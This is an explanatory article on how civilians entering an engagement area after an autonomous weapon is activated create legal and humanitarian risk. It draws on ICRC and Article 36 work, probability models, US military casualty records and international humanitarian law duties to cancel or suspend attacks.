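# Civilians entering an engagement area after an autonomous weapon is activated

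## What can change between activating an autonomous weapon and its strike?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action in order to strike. How long it then waits depends on the type: a gun that defends a ship against missiles may fire within seconds, while a landmine can lie in the ground for years. People and vehicles keep moving in the meantime. Civilians arrive who were nowhere near when the user switched the weapon on, soldiers surrender, and a truck that carried ammunition in the morning carries furniture in the afternoon. So a user can be right about everything at activation, and the weapon can still kill people whom the law protects. (That is a different failure from mistaking a school for a barracks at the outset, which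 can happen with any weapon.)

Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The core of the definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 with that wording somewhat changed. Shortly before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. The chair also distinguished attacks in which the planners themselves pick a group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, from attacks in which they give the system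 a class of targets and it determines which objects within that class to strike. Systems of the second kind stay within the definition, and changes on the ground after activation are especially a problem for them.

### From activation to strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes how an autonomous weapon works. After activation, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or an electromagnetic signal in the surroundings. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a stored description such as the shape or infrared signature of one type of military vehicle. If the readings match, the weapon strikes. This process does not require artificial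 intelligence and can be as simple as a spring under a pressure plate.

*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from the British non-profit Article 36, uses landmines to show that a target profile can match more than its intended targets. A common profile for an anti-personnel mine is "weight greater than 10kg". This is meant to detect enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat also meets it. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kg to go off has a stricter profile, but a bus would still set it off.

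Every target profile only approximates the targets it is meant to match. Engineers can narrow a profile, but it will then miss real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it. A broader profile matches more real targets, along with more of everything else. Article 36 points out that errors become more likely the longer the weapon runs and the more objects it encounters.

The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a target profile, an engagement area (the whole area within which the activated weapon may strike) and usually a time limit. She does not choose which object will trigger the strike, when and where in that area it will happen, or who will be nearby, and according to the ICRC she will probably not know these things either. Better reconnaissance helps only to a degree, because some of these facts are not yet settled when she activates the weapon. For example, if she activates it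 at 2:00, a truck that matches the profile at 2:50 may still be in another district at the time of activation.

The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous if it only navigates by itself or locks on to a target a person has already picked. In both cases, the user knows what the weapon is supposed to hit.

### Three kinds of change

The facts can go wrong after activation in three ways, and they need names because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

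The simplest change is *civilians nearby*. The target itself is unchanged and still valid, but civilians enter its effect area. This is the area around one target in which a strike can kill, injure or damage, and it is smaller than the engagement area.

A *civilian match* happens when a civilian or civilian object enters the engagement area and fits the target profile, so the weapon strikes it. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets enemy soldiers' repurposed utility trucks. Such a weapon has a high risk of hitting similarly shaped trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

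Another possible change is *lost status*, in which something that matches the profile stops being a lawful target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Its shape and engine stay the same throughout. A person's status can change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders, or is defenceless because of a wound, is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack him.

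Three principles of IHL are relevant here. Under distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The principle of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, which includes calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

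Civilians near the target change the proportionality calculation, but a strike may still be lawful if the target is important enough. It is worse if a civilian or civilian object fits the weapon's target profile, or if the intended target is no longer a lawful one, because the weapon would then strike someone or something that nobody may attack.

### An hour over a road

In a hypothetical case, enemy forces are moving ammunition along a country road in three six-wheeled cargo trucks, one of them requisitioned from a local farmer. An officer has a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area before it strikes. She sets the target profile to the outline and engine heat of a six-wheeled truck, the engagement area to a square five kilometres on each side, and the time limit to one hour. This model has no radio link, so she cannot call it back.

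An operator activates an autonomous weapon at 14:00. Reconnaissance from a few minutes earlier shows three six-wheeled vehicles in the square, all in military use, and no civilians, and this is still accurate when she activates the weapon.

At 14:15 one of the army trucks stops at a well. A woman and two children walk down from the hills to fill their water cans and stand ten metres from the truck. The truck is as lawful a target as it was at 14:00, but civilians are now nearby. The munition is over the far corner of the square. If it had been overhead, its sensors would have registered a truck with a warm engine, and it would have struck.

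At 14:30 the soldiers finish unloading the farmer's truck and return it to him, and he sets off for home. The truck no longer has military status, but nothing in the target profile reflects that change. The munition passes over without a match because trees happen to cover that stretch of road.

At 14:40 a displaced family drives into the square from the south, carrying their household goods in their own six-wheeled truck. No army has ever used the truck, and it was some thirty kilometres away when the officer activated the weapon. As soon as it enters the square, it is a civilian vehicle there that matches the target profile. At 14:50 the munition flies over the open stretch of the road, its sensor readings match the profile, and it strikes the family.

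The weapon did not malfunction, and its sensors correctly detected a six-wheeled truck with a warm engine. Even a flawless detector of six-wheeled trucks would have produced the same result.

The chance of striking a civilian truck also changed during the hour. If the munition is equally likely to come across any of the six-wheelers in the square first, that chance is zero out of three at 14:00. It rises to one in three after the farmer gets his truck back, and to two in four once the family has driven in. Article 36 points out that, for weapons that strike only once, the chance of hitting a military vehicle falls as the number of civilian vehicles in the area grows. After the officer made her calculation at 14:00, the expected military gain fell and the expected civilian harm rose.

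I've been kind to the officer in one respect.

The case assumes that she had no reason to expect refugees on that road. If it was a known escape route, activating the weapon at 14:00 was already a mistake, because the ICRC regards it as an indiscriminate attack to activate such a weapon where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

### The shell that nobody can call back

An artillery crew cannot recall a shell after firing it, and armies have fired shells for centuries, so the missing radio link alone does not explain the problem. Circumstances can also change while a shell is in flight. Suppose the officer had instead ordered a single shell at 14:00 against a truck standing at a crossroads, with a flight time of about a minute. In that minute a civilian could walk up to the crossroads, or the driver could climb out with his hands raised.

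Much less can change between firing a conventional weapon and its strike. Article 36 describes guns, artillery and ordinary bombs as weapons that apply force to a "where and when", because a person judges that the target is at a certain place at a certain time and sends the force there. Autonomous weapons apply force to a "what", wherever and whenever it appears within the limits. The officer's shell exposes one spot, which she has just observed, for one minute, while her loitering munition exposes twenty-five square kilometres for an hour. The shell also could not have followed the family's truck to a different part of the road at 14:50.

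The shell also has disadvantages. Intelligence about the crossroads may be wrong, and if the truck drives away during the flight, the shell lands there anyway. Article 36 acknowledges that militaries see advantages in sensor-triggered weapons because they can hit targets whose position the commander does not know, they react faster, and they may strike more precisely or with less explosive force. A small warhead could do less damage than a barrage across the whole road, provided it finds the right truck.

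### How armed forces have used these weapons so far

Several types of autonomous weapon have been in service for a long time. The ICRC lists close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns and other defences used on warships against incoming missiles; active protection systems, which defend armoured vehicles against rockets and other projectiles; sensor-fused munitions, which detect the heat and shape of armoured vehicles; certain loitering munitions, including some that target enemy radars; and mines. Some of these are autonomous only in certain modes.

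Armed forces have mostly placed tight limits on their use of autonomous weapons other than mines. According to the ICRC, these weapons typically target missiles, military radars or warships. Most operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out. Many are fixed in one place. A human operator supervises almost all these weapons in real time and can intervene.

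These habits happen to handle the three kinds of change fairly well. An incoming missile cannot surrender or return to civilian use, and it is in the air too briefly for much else to change. Keeping civilians out of the area removes both bystanders and civilian matches to the target profile, as long as the barrier holds. The choice of target also helps. The ICRC notes that a weapon triggered by the signature of a particular type of enemy submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one. Tanks, warships and military radars are what lawyers call military objectives by nature, and their status varies far less than that of a requisitioned truck or a hotel where troops are sleeping. Some risk remains, and Article 36 notes that even anti-missile systems, which few people find objectionable, have had problematic incidents.

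Mines show the danger of using such weapons without tight limits on time and place. Armies left them active for long periods where civilians lived, and the harm was bad enough that most states agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines.

The ICRC worries that the limits on where armed forces use other autonomous weapons, and what they use them against, are now loosening. It points to swarms, the rapid spread of AI in targeting, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. The truck case is an example of these newer uses, since a mobile weapon on the attack is searching for objects that are military only because of their present use, on a road that anyone can drive down.

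It is harder to say how far the loosening has gone, because the ICRC describes a trend without giving figures. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, though the coalition is campaigning for a treaty and has a reason to stress urgency. An AFP report in Citizen Digital, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, also says that countries are already developing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. These reports establish that the weapons are in use, but not how often they have searched for targets in areas civilians could enter.

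## How likely are civilians to arrive, and how do time and area change the risk?

The officer in the truck case could not have known that a family would drive into her square at 14:40, but she could have asked how likely such an event was. She would have needed two probabilities: the chance that any civilians enter the engagement area while the weapon is active, and the chance that civilians are inside the effect area when it strikes. For the same square and afternoon, the first can be 86% and the second 0.03%, and a longer time limit affects them differently.

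### Does anyone come in?

Suppose that groups of civilians (a family in a car, say, or a woman with two children) enter the square at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ groups per hour. Divide the time T for which the weapon is active into n very short slices. The chance that a group enters during any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance that every slice passes without an arrival is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT). The chance that at least one group enters is therefore:

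P(someone enters) = 1 − exp(−λT)

If an average of two groups of civilians arrive an hour, the chance that at least one enters the area is 39% for a weapon that is active for 15 minutes and 86% for one that is active for an hour. During the one-minute flight of an artillery shell, it is about 3%. To keep the chance below 10%, the officer would have to limit the weapon's active time to about three minutes.

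A larger engagement area usually means more arrivals, but the increase depends on how people enter. If they come from every direction, arrivals grow in proportion to the length of the boundary. Doubling each side of the square to ten kilometres doubles λ to four groups an hour and raises the chance of at least one arrival in an hour to 98%. If everyone comes along a single road, the extra area adds hardly any arrivals, because the same cars drive through the larger square.

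This probability matters most for a civilian match, which can happen anywhere in the square. If one group in ten travels in a six-wheeled truck, such trucks arrive at a rate of 0.2 per hour, and the chance that at least one comes in is 5% in 15 minutes and 18% in an hour. The chance that the munition strikes a newly arrived civilian truck is lower, because it may find an army truck first or never pass over the civilian one, but the upper limit on that chance rises with every extra minute.

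### Is anyone close to the strike?

For civilians who merely happen to be near a lawful target, what counts is how densely people are spread over the area. The average number of groups in the square equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average length of stay. Two groups an hour, each staying half an hour, means one group present on average. Dividing by the 25 square kilometres gives a density ρ of 0.04 groups per square kilometre. If the effect area is a, and civilians are no more likely to be near the target than anywhere else, then:

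P(someone is in the effect area) = 1 − exp(−ρa)

An effect area with a radius of 50 metres covers about 0.00785 square kilometres. The result is 0.03%, or about one strike in 3,200.

T does not appear in this formula. As long as people leave as fast as they arrive, the square is no fuller at 17:00 than at 15:00, and a single strike carries the same risk at either time. But if the square is empty at activation, the density starts at zero and rises for the first half hour, until the first arrivals begin to leave.

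| Time since activation | Chance that a group has entered the square | Chance that a group is within 50 metres of a strike at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | 0.001% |
| 15 minutes | 39% | 0.016% |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 0.03% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 0.03% |
| 3 hours | 99.8% | 0.03% |

Location and warhead affect the risk far more than time does. The same strike has a 7.6% chance of catching someone in a village with ten groups per square kilometre, and a 79% chance in a market with 200. Doubling the radius of the effect area quadruples the area, a, and at low densities roughly quadruples the risk.

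The size of the engagement area has little effect on the density of civilians inside it. If the officer doubles each side of the square and people wander in from all directions, twice as many groups arrive and each takes twice as long to cross, so four times as many are inside at any moment. The area is also four times as large, so the density is unchanged. A larger square endangers bystanders mainly because it includes places unlike the ones she looked at, such as a village behind the next hill.

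The analysis so far is for a single strike. If a weapon can strike n times in different places, the chance that at least one strike catches a bystander is 1 − exp(−nρa). At the village density, ten strikes raise that chance to 54%. A longer time limit therefore increases the danger to bystanders if the weapon can use the extra time to strike again.

### The estimate gets worse

Even with one strike and a steady average, the officer's estimate of ρ becomes less reliable over time. She measured the density at 14:00. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that people from a nearby village will spread across the square by 15:00, raising the density from 0.04 to 10 groups per square kilometre. Her expected risk for a strike at 15:00 is then about 0.8%, some 25 times her original figure, and nearly all of it comes from a scenario she considers unlikely. A longer time limit gives more such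 scenarios time to happen.

The assumption that civilians arrive independently is also often wrong. During an evacuation, they travel together. If the long-run average is still two groups an hour, but they come in convoys of twenty groups, a convoy arrives once every ten hours on average. The chance that anyone enters during a given hour is then about 10%, compared with 86% for independent arrivals, but each arrival brings twenty groups at once. A ceasefire can fill a road that has been empty for days, so traffic on those days is a poor guide to the ceasefire's first hour. Markets are easier to plan for because they run on a schedule, provided the commander knows it.

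The model's most serious failure is that it assumes people are spread evenly over the square, when civilians and targets are often in the same places. Army trucks and civilians use the same roads, for example. If the one group in the officer's square is always somewhere on a five-kilometre stretch of road, and the target is on that road too, the effect area covers 100 metres of the stretch. The chance that the group is inside it is then 2%, about 60 times what the formula gave.

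Some target locations, such as checkpoints and intersections, make civilians stop. In March 2015 American aircraft bombed a checkpoint run by the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Iraq. According to CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, two vehicles had parked inside the target area before the strike while other cars continued to pass through. Defense News' *Pentagon four likely civilian deaths in March airstrikes* (2015) reports that four people, probably civilians, got out of the two vehicles after the aircraft had released its weapons and just before the weapons hit. They had apparently been sitting in the parked cars, where the aircrew could not see them. In September 2015, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an American aircraft fired at a fighter on a motorcycle who had stopped at an intersection. Another vehicle pulled up while the weapon was on its way, and the strike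 killed two civilians.

### How American planners treat passers-by

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the US military's formal five-level procedure for estimating how much harm a strike will do to civilians. Planners first mark out a hazard area around the target, sized according to the weapon, and check whether it contains anything civilian. If it does, they move up a level and consider restrictions such as a delayed fuze or a different aimpoint. At the fifth level, they estimate casualties from tables of population density.

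In the terms of the model, the tables supply a value of ρ for people who live or work in particular kinds of buildings. The method "does not account for unknown transient civilian or noncombatant personnel" near a target, such as cars passing on roads and people walking down the street, if planners cannot predict their presence with reasonable certainty. Instead, the Joint Chiefs advise pattern-of-life analysis, which means watching a place to learn when and where people gather, and scheduling strikes around those gatherings when possible. The 2009 edition of the same instruction makes commanders responsible for using due diligence to find such gatherings, but neither edition gives a figure for individual pedestrians.

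Leaving out passers-by is understandable, because in many places any number for them would be little more than a guess. But it means an estimate can be "low" even if there is a busy road next to the target. Both editions also call the estimates "perishable", yet the 2009 edition accepts imagery up to 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed. Imagery that old may be good enough for assessing buildings, but it doesn't help predict who will be on the road at the time of an attack.

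Planners normally measure the hazard area outward from a known aimpoint, which the user of an autonomous weapon does not have. Measuring from the edge of the whole engagement area, as the 2009 edition does for some area targets, would put every house in the officer's 25 square kilometres inside the hazard area. The estimate would then no longer distinguish a strike in an empty field from one beside a school.

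### Two minutes in a courtyard

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led CENTCOM, described the day hour by hour in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. ... Hold a Press Briefing* (2021). Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and more than a hundred civilians. Intelligence indicated that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. From 08:52, the strike team followed one for about eight hours as it carried men, bags and jugs around the city. At 16:51 the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and at 16:53 a Hellfire missile hit it. The team had reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. The team chose that moment partly because it expected a strike on a stationary car to be less dangerous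 to civilians.

The team was wrong about the target from the beginning, because the car was never a threat. That error was separate from the children's late arrival. The journalist Azmat Khan said in an interview on Yellowstone Public Radio (2022) that, according to the family, the driver's children, nieces and nephews ran out to greet him, and one of the boys climbed in to help drive the car. The target drew the civilians to it, and a model that assumes people move independently of the target would give almost no weight to this possibility. In eight hours of surveillance, the team had learned a good deal about grown men driving through streets but very little about this courtyard. McKenzie said that the urgency had left no time for pattern-of-life analysis.

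Lieutenant General Said, the Air Force inspector general, led a later investigation that found evidence of a child on the video two minutes before launch. But he said this was "100 per cent not obvious" unless one was looking for it, the NZ Herald reported. Accounts of the timing differ. According to ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle in Kabul*, the operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes with children present, whereas McKenzie's timeline leaves only two minutes between the car's arrival and the strike. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that a separate CIA warning of probable civilians at the site came too late, when the missile was already in the air.

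The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) accepts that the team wrongly assessed who was in the target area, and recommends a review of how strike teams check for civilians. The Kabul strike was therefore only partly a case of people arriving too late for anyone to react. For a short interval, the cameras recorded a child and nobody on the team noticed.

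### After the weapon was released

The best evidence that late arrivals like those in Kabul are common comes from *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation. Through information requests and lawsuits, the newspaper obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. In more than half of those cases, someone entered the target area between firing and impact. These strikes usually killed one or two people, so together they account for only 10% of the civilian casualties that the military acknowledged.

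An older official list has a similar proportion of cases. CENTCOM's *November 9* (2016) describes 24 airstrikes that may have killed 64 civilians and injured 8. In 13 of the 24, the civilians entered the target area after the aircraft released its weapon, and those 13 strikes account for 24 deaths and all the injuries. That is a much larger share of the casualties than Khan's 10%, probably because her records include a few very deadly strikes, such as one in Mosul in March 2017 that killed at least 103 civilians.

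Khan argues that the military could have prevented many of these deaths with a wider camera view or another drone, though officials often describe them as unavoidable. When American forces attacked a senior ISIS figure at a funeral in February 2017, they had two surveillance aircraft and used both to zoom in on the target. The strike injured two civilians, and the military's own review noted that another aircraft could have covered more of the scene. Sometimes the crews clearly did try to prevent civilian deaths. Before one strike on a mortar position in Mosul, operators called off the release twice because civilians had come into view, and on the third attempt shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart down the road.

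Simple arithmetic supports Khan on pedestrians. A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds, so anyone who will reach the effect area on foot before impact is already close to it when the weapon is fired, and a slightly wider picture would include them. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in the same time, so the crew would need to watch every approach road to see it coming.

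However, the military may sometimes mislabel these cases. One entry on the CENTCOM list, dated 15 June 2016 near Mosul, records two people injured after entering the target area. Khan investigated a strike that day near Mosul University and found that five civilians were killed and four wounded. Of the dead, one man had been in the courtyard of his house, one person at a fruit stand under a tarpaulin, another under the awning of an ice cream shop, and a father and daughter in a car. The military had counted only two injured people, who, according to Khan, were visible in footage from before the strike. If this is the same strike, as the date, place and count suggest, it is doubtful that the two injured people entered the target area as the entry describes, and the entry omits the five deaths.

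Khan found that failure to detect civilians was a factor in a fifth of the cases in the military's documents. Among the credible cases whose sites her team visited, it was a factor in 37% and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. Analysts sometimes scanned an area for as little as 11 seconds before deciding it was clear. Some of the people recorded as late arrivals may have been there all along.

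### Why the records do not give a probability

To turn these cases into a risk per strike, we need the total number of strikes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed several thousand incidents, defines the rate of civilian harm as the number of strikes that harmed civilians divided by the total number of strikes. In 2017 CENTCOM put the share of engagements with a credible report of civilian casualties at 0.24%. If late arrivals were involved in just over half of those, they contributed to roughly one engagement in 800.

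That figure is almost certainly too low. Khan and a sociologist had earlier conducted an on-the-ground investigation of 103 airstrikes in northern Iraq, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that one in five of those strikes had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. Multiplying the one in 800 by 31 would not reliably correct it, because the missing deaths may have had different causes from the recorded ones. People sleeping unseen inside a house are much easier to overlook than someone who walks into view.

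The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists three strikes in Yemen in 2025 that killed 153 civilians, more than half of them at the port of Ras Isa, and injured 243. Another 15 incidents were still under assessment. The entries give the date, place and number of casualties, but not whether anyone arrived after the weapon was released. The department may have this information, because it has required its commands since December 2023 to identify and document the causes of civilian harm. Until it is published, Khan's analysis of strikes from 2014 to 2018 is still the best available count.

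### From piloted strikes to autonomous weapons

People directed all of these strikes, which affects how to interpret "more than half". They chose the target, watched it, and in most cases looked at it shortly before firing.

Suppose an operator checks the same 100-metre-wide effect area 30 seconds before impact and fires only if it is clear. A family having lunch there for half an hour would almost certainly be visible, and she would hold fire. Somebody walking straight across takes about 70 seconds, so the check catches more than half of the pedestrians who would be there at impact. A car driving through at 50 kilometres an hour takes seven seconds, so the check catches none of the cars that would be there at impact. The civilians missed by the check are therefore mostly people on the move. Late arrivals would make up a large share of the remaining cases even if the total risk were small,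 and a high share can partly result from the check working for everyone else.

An autonomous weapon may go an hour without a person looking at the target area. By then, the officer can no longer use her check at activation to judge whether the car, the pedestrian or the family at lunch is in the area. The check is still of some use for people who stay put for hours, such as hospital patients. So if a force replaced piloted strikes with autonomous ones and changed nothing else, late arrivals like those in the Pentagon records would still be at risk, and so would the people whom the last look used to protect.

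Other things would probably change too. The weapon's own sensors can check the target less than a second before the strike, later than any pilot can. Whether this makes up for the lack of a human check depends on how often the sensors fail to detect a civilian who is there. A smaller warhead reduces a. The setting matters at least as much. Khan's records come largely from a campaign in and around crowded cities, while for an autonomous weapon that attacks warships on the open sea, ρ is close to zero for as long as the weapon is active.

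The records also cannot show whether a machine would do better or worse than the crews, because they cover only strikes that led to reports of civilian casualties. The two aborted releases in Mosul are in the files because the third attempt killed someone. If a crew saw a civilian, held fire and hit the target safely ten minutes later, nobody had reason to write an assessment.

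## What does the law require when the situation changes?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains most of the rules on how attackers must protect civilians. Article 57 of the protocol deals with precautions in attack, and its paragraph 2(b) sets out the duty to cancel or suspend. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, treat Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. (Both authors taught law at the US Naval War College.)

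Under Article 57, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Before an attack starts, the people who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, and refrain from the attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. Under paragraph 2(b), an attack must stop if it later becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

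In the truck case, the two civilian trucks would trigger this duty outright, but the woman and children at the well would trigger it only if the expected harm to them were excessive. This assumes that somebody knows the trucks and the people are there.

### Cancelling and suspending

An attacker who cancels an attack gives it up, while one who suspends it may resume it. The operators in Mosul who twice called off a release because civilians had come into view were suspending their attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that a new attack presumably requires new legal assessments, whereas resuming a suspended one may not. The study adds that it can be hard to tell the two apart, for example when a user changes the target profile halfway through.

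Suppose the officer had a radio link, paused her munition at 14:15 when the woman and children reached the well, and resumed at 14:35 after they had left. If this is still the same attack, she could argue that her 14:00 assessment is good enough. But since then the soldiers have given the farmer his truck back. The safer view is that constant care requires her to reassess before she resumes, whether or not this is a new attack.

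Some weapons can only be cancelled, not paused. If the officer's only option is to make the munition destroy itself, she has a reason to hesitate, because sparing the family at the well would mean losing the weapon even though they will be gone in ten minutes.

### Apparent to whom?

Paragraph 2(b) applies once it "becomes apparent" that something is wrong. It does not specify to whom, but presumably this means a person. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a later SIPRI study that draws on a workshop with 27 legal experts, treats it as well established that IHL applies to humans and not to machines. So if the munition's camera records the children at the well and nobody sees the picture, nothing has become apparent in the ordinary sense.

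Taken alone, this would reward officers for knowing less, because an officer with a live video feed could breach the duty several times an hour, while one without a radio link could hardly ever breach it.

Other rules make ignorance less of an excuse. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) describes the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under it, courts judge commanders by their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. Lawyers could dispute what counts as reasonably available. One could argue that the child in the Kabul video was too easy to miss to count, and another could reply that a team about to fire a missile into a family's courtyard should have been looking for children.

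According to the ICRC, attackers must also collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack itself. An officer who could have watched the square and chose not to may therefore have breached this duty, even if she never learned of the family. It is harder to judge an officer who could not watch because her only munition had no link.

### What is feasible, and at what moment?

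The word "feasible" qualifies the duties to verify targets and to choose weapons carefully, but it does not appear in the treaty's sentence on cancelling an attack, so Bruun and colleagues paraphrase that sentence as an unqualified "must". The ICRC, which also relies on customary law, describes a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. The ICRC's version makes more sense because the treaty sentence, read literally, would put an artillery crew in breach whenever a child walked up to the target while the shell was in the air, even though the crew could do nothing about it.

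Several states and treaties define feasible as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt and Thurnher apply this definition to a commander using an autonomous weapon. If she could first send a surveillance drone to narrow down where the enemy is, and this would measurably reduce the risk of hitting civilians, she must do so. She does not have to if the drone would probably be shot down without helping much to identify targets, or if it is needed more urgently elsewhere, perhaps to protect other civilians. The test is what a reasonable attacker would do in her place.

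But what is feasible depends on the time at which it is judged. Suppose a scout radios the officer at 14:35 that the farmer has his truck back. It is now apparent to her that one of the trucks in the square is civilian, but she cannot communicate with the munition, so no precaution is feasible. At 14:00 she may have had several options, such as using a munition with a link, setting a shorter time limit, or waiting. She has complied if the law applies only to what she could do at 14:35, but she may not have if it also applies to her choice at 14:00. Boulanin and colleagues note that people who rely on feasibility to reject a general duty of supervision do not specify whether "at the time" means at activation or when the weapon reaches the target area.

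### When does the attack begin?

Most of these duties concern "attacks", which Article 49 of the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary" without specifying when they begin or end. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, but the officer activated her munition at 14:00 and it struck at 14:50, and it is unclear whether she was attacking anyone during those fifty minutes.

The ICRC acknowledges that views diverge, but it considers each selection and engagement of a target to be a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. The attack on the displaced family therefore began at 14:00, when they were still about thirty kilometres away. Dating each attack from activation ties every strike to the last moment at which a human had to act, and so to a human who is answerable for it. At activation, the user must assess whether every possible strike would be lawful, whatever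 triggers it, across the whole engagement area and for the whole active period. She must also account for all reasonably foreseeable changes during that period.

One of the ICRC's two reasons for this reading is that humans must make the legal assessments and can only make them before activation, since the weapon needs no human intervention afterwards. But people can make some assessments after activation. Users may still be able to intervene when the weapon doesn't need them to, and the ICRC itself wants them to monitor their weapons and stop them when necessary.

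The comparison with mines is more persuasive. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, adapts part of Additional Protocol I's ban on indiscriminate attacks. Boulanin and colleagues observe that its drafters replaced "indiscriminate attacks" with "indiscriminate use", which they defined as any "placement" of such weapons that breaks the listed rules. So a soldier has to comply when laying a mine, however much later someone steps on it. Activating an autonomous weapon is the act most like laying a mine. A possible exception is a weapon that the user activates far away and that starts searching only when it arrives. The attack might then begin on arrival.

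Another approach is to say that an attack begins when a person or object comes into direct danger. Boulanin and colleagues show that this could lead to almost any answer. Danger might begin when the weapon selects the family's truck for a strike, when it first identifies the truck as a possible target, or at activation, because from then on everything in the square is exposed. The attack would end when the danger ends, which could be when someone deactivates the weapon, when it runs out of munitions, or when it stops searching.

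The United States has suggested that activating a weapon may not be an attack. In a 2019 working paper that Boulanin and colleagues quote, it argued that IHL requirements apply to attacks, not to firing or activating weapons as such, and that a single firing might be only part of an attack.

If the attack begins only when the weapon selects a target, the officer still has obligations before then, because constant care applies to all military operations and the duties of planners apply before any attack. But the checks tied to the attack itself would fall due at 14:50, when no human is doing anything. Depending on whether checks by a machine count, this view could support the strictest rule on supervision, which requires a human to be watching at 14:50, or a very permissive one, which relies on the weapon's own checks.

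### One attack or several?

Whether civilian harm is excessive can also depend on how many strikes count as one attack, because commanders weigh the harm expected from an attack against its expected military advantage. Suppose a weapon destroys two full ammunition trucks on an empty stretch of road and then a nearly empty one, killing a family of four beside it. Judged separately, the last strike probably causes excessive harm. If all three strikes are one attack, the commander weighs the four deaths against the destruction of three trucks, and the harm may not be excessive.

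Eleven states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, hold that military advantage must be assessed for an attack as a whole, not for isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts this within limits. If a force launches loitering munitions against several radars as part of an attack on an enemy's air defence system, the advantage of each strike can include its contribution to the whole attack, but this does not extend to strikes that merely happen during the same active period. Even a large attack must be a finite event with defined limits, so a commander cannot justify a death today by what the weapon might achieve next week.

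Pooling strikes into one attack also affects the duty to cancel. If each strike is a separate attack, an officer who learns that the farmer's truck is civilian has to prevent the strike on it and can let the others go ahead. If the munition cannot distinguish the truck from its targets, she can protect the farmer only by stopping all the strikes.

### Why must this weapon be stoppable?

Artillery shells are lawful even though nobody can recall them, so it seems arbitrary to hold loitering munitions to a stricter standard, especially if they hit fewer civilians than a barrage would.

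Wood, who works on military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, gives a philosophical basis for this objection, arguing that only agents can attack and that a weapon is not an agent. After deployment, an autonomous weapon carries out a process, much as a guided missile follows its programming or a shell its trajectory. The human who deployed it made the relevant choice, and the legality of that choice depends on what she could reasonably expect. Wood holds that the principle of distinction regulates how weapons are used, and sees no general reason why an autonomous weapon could not meet it.

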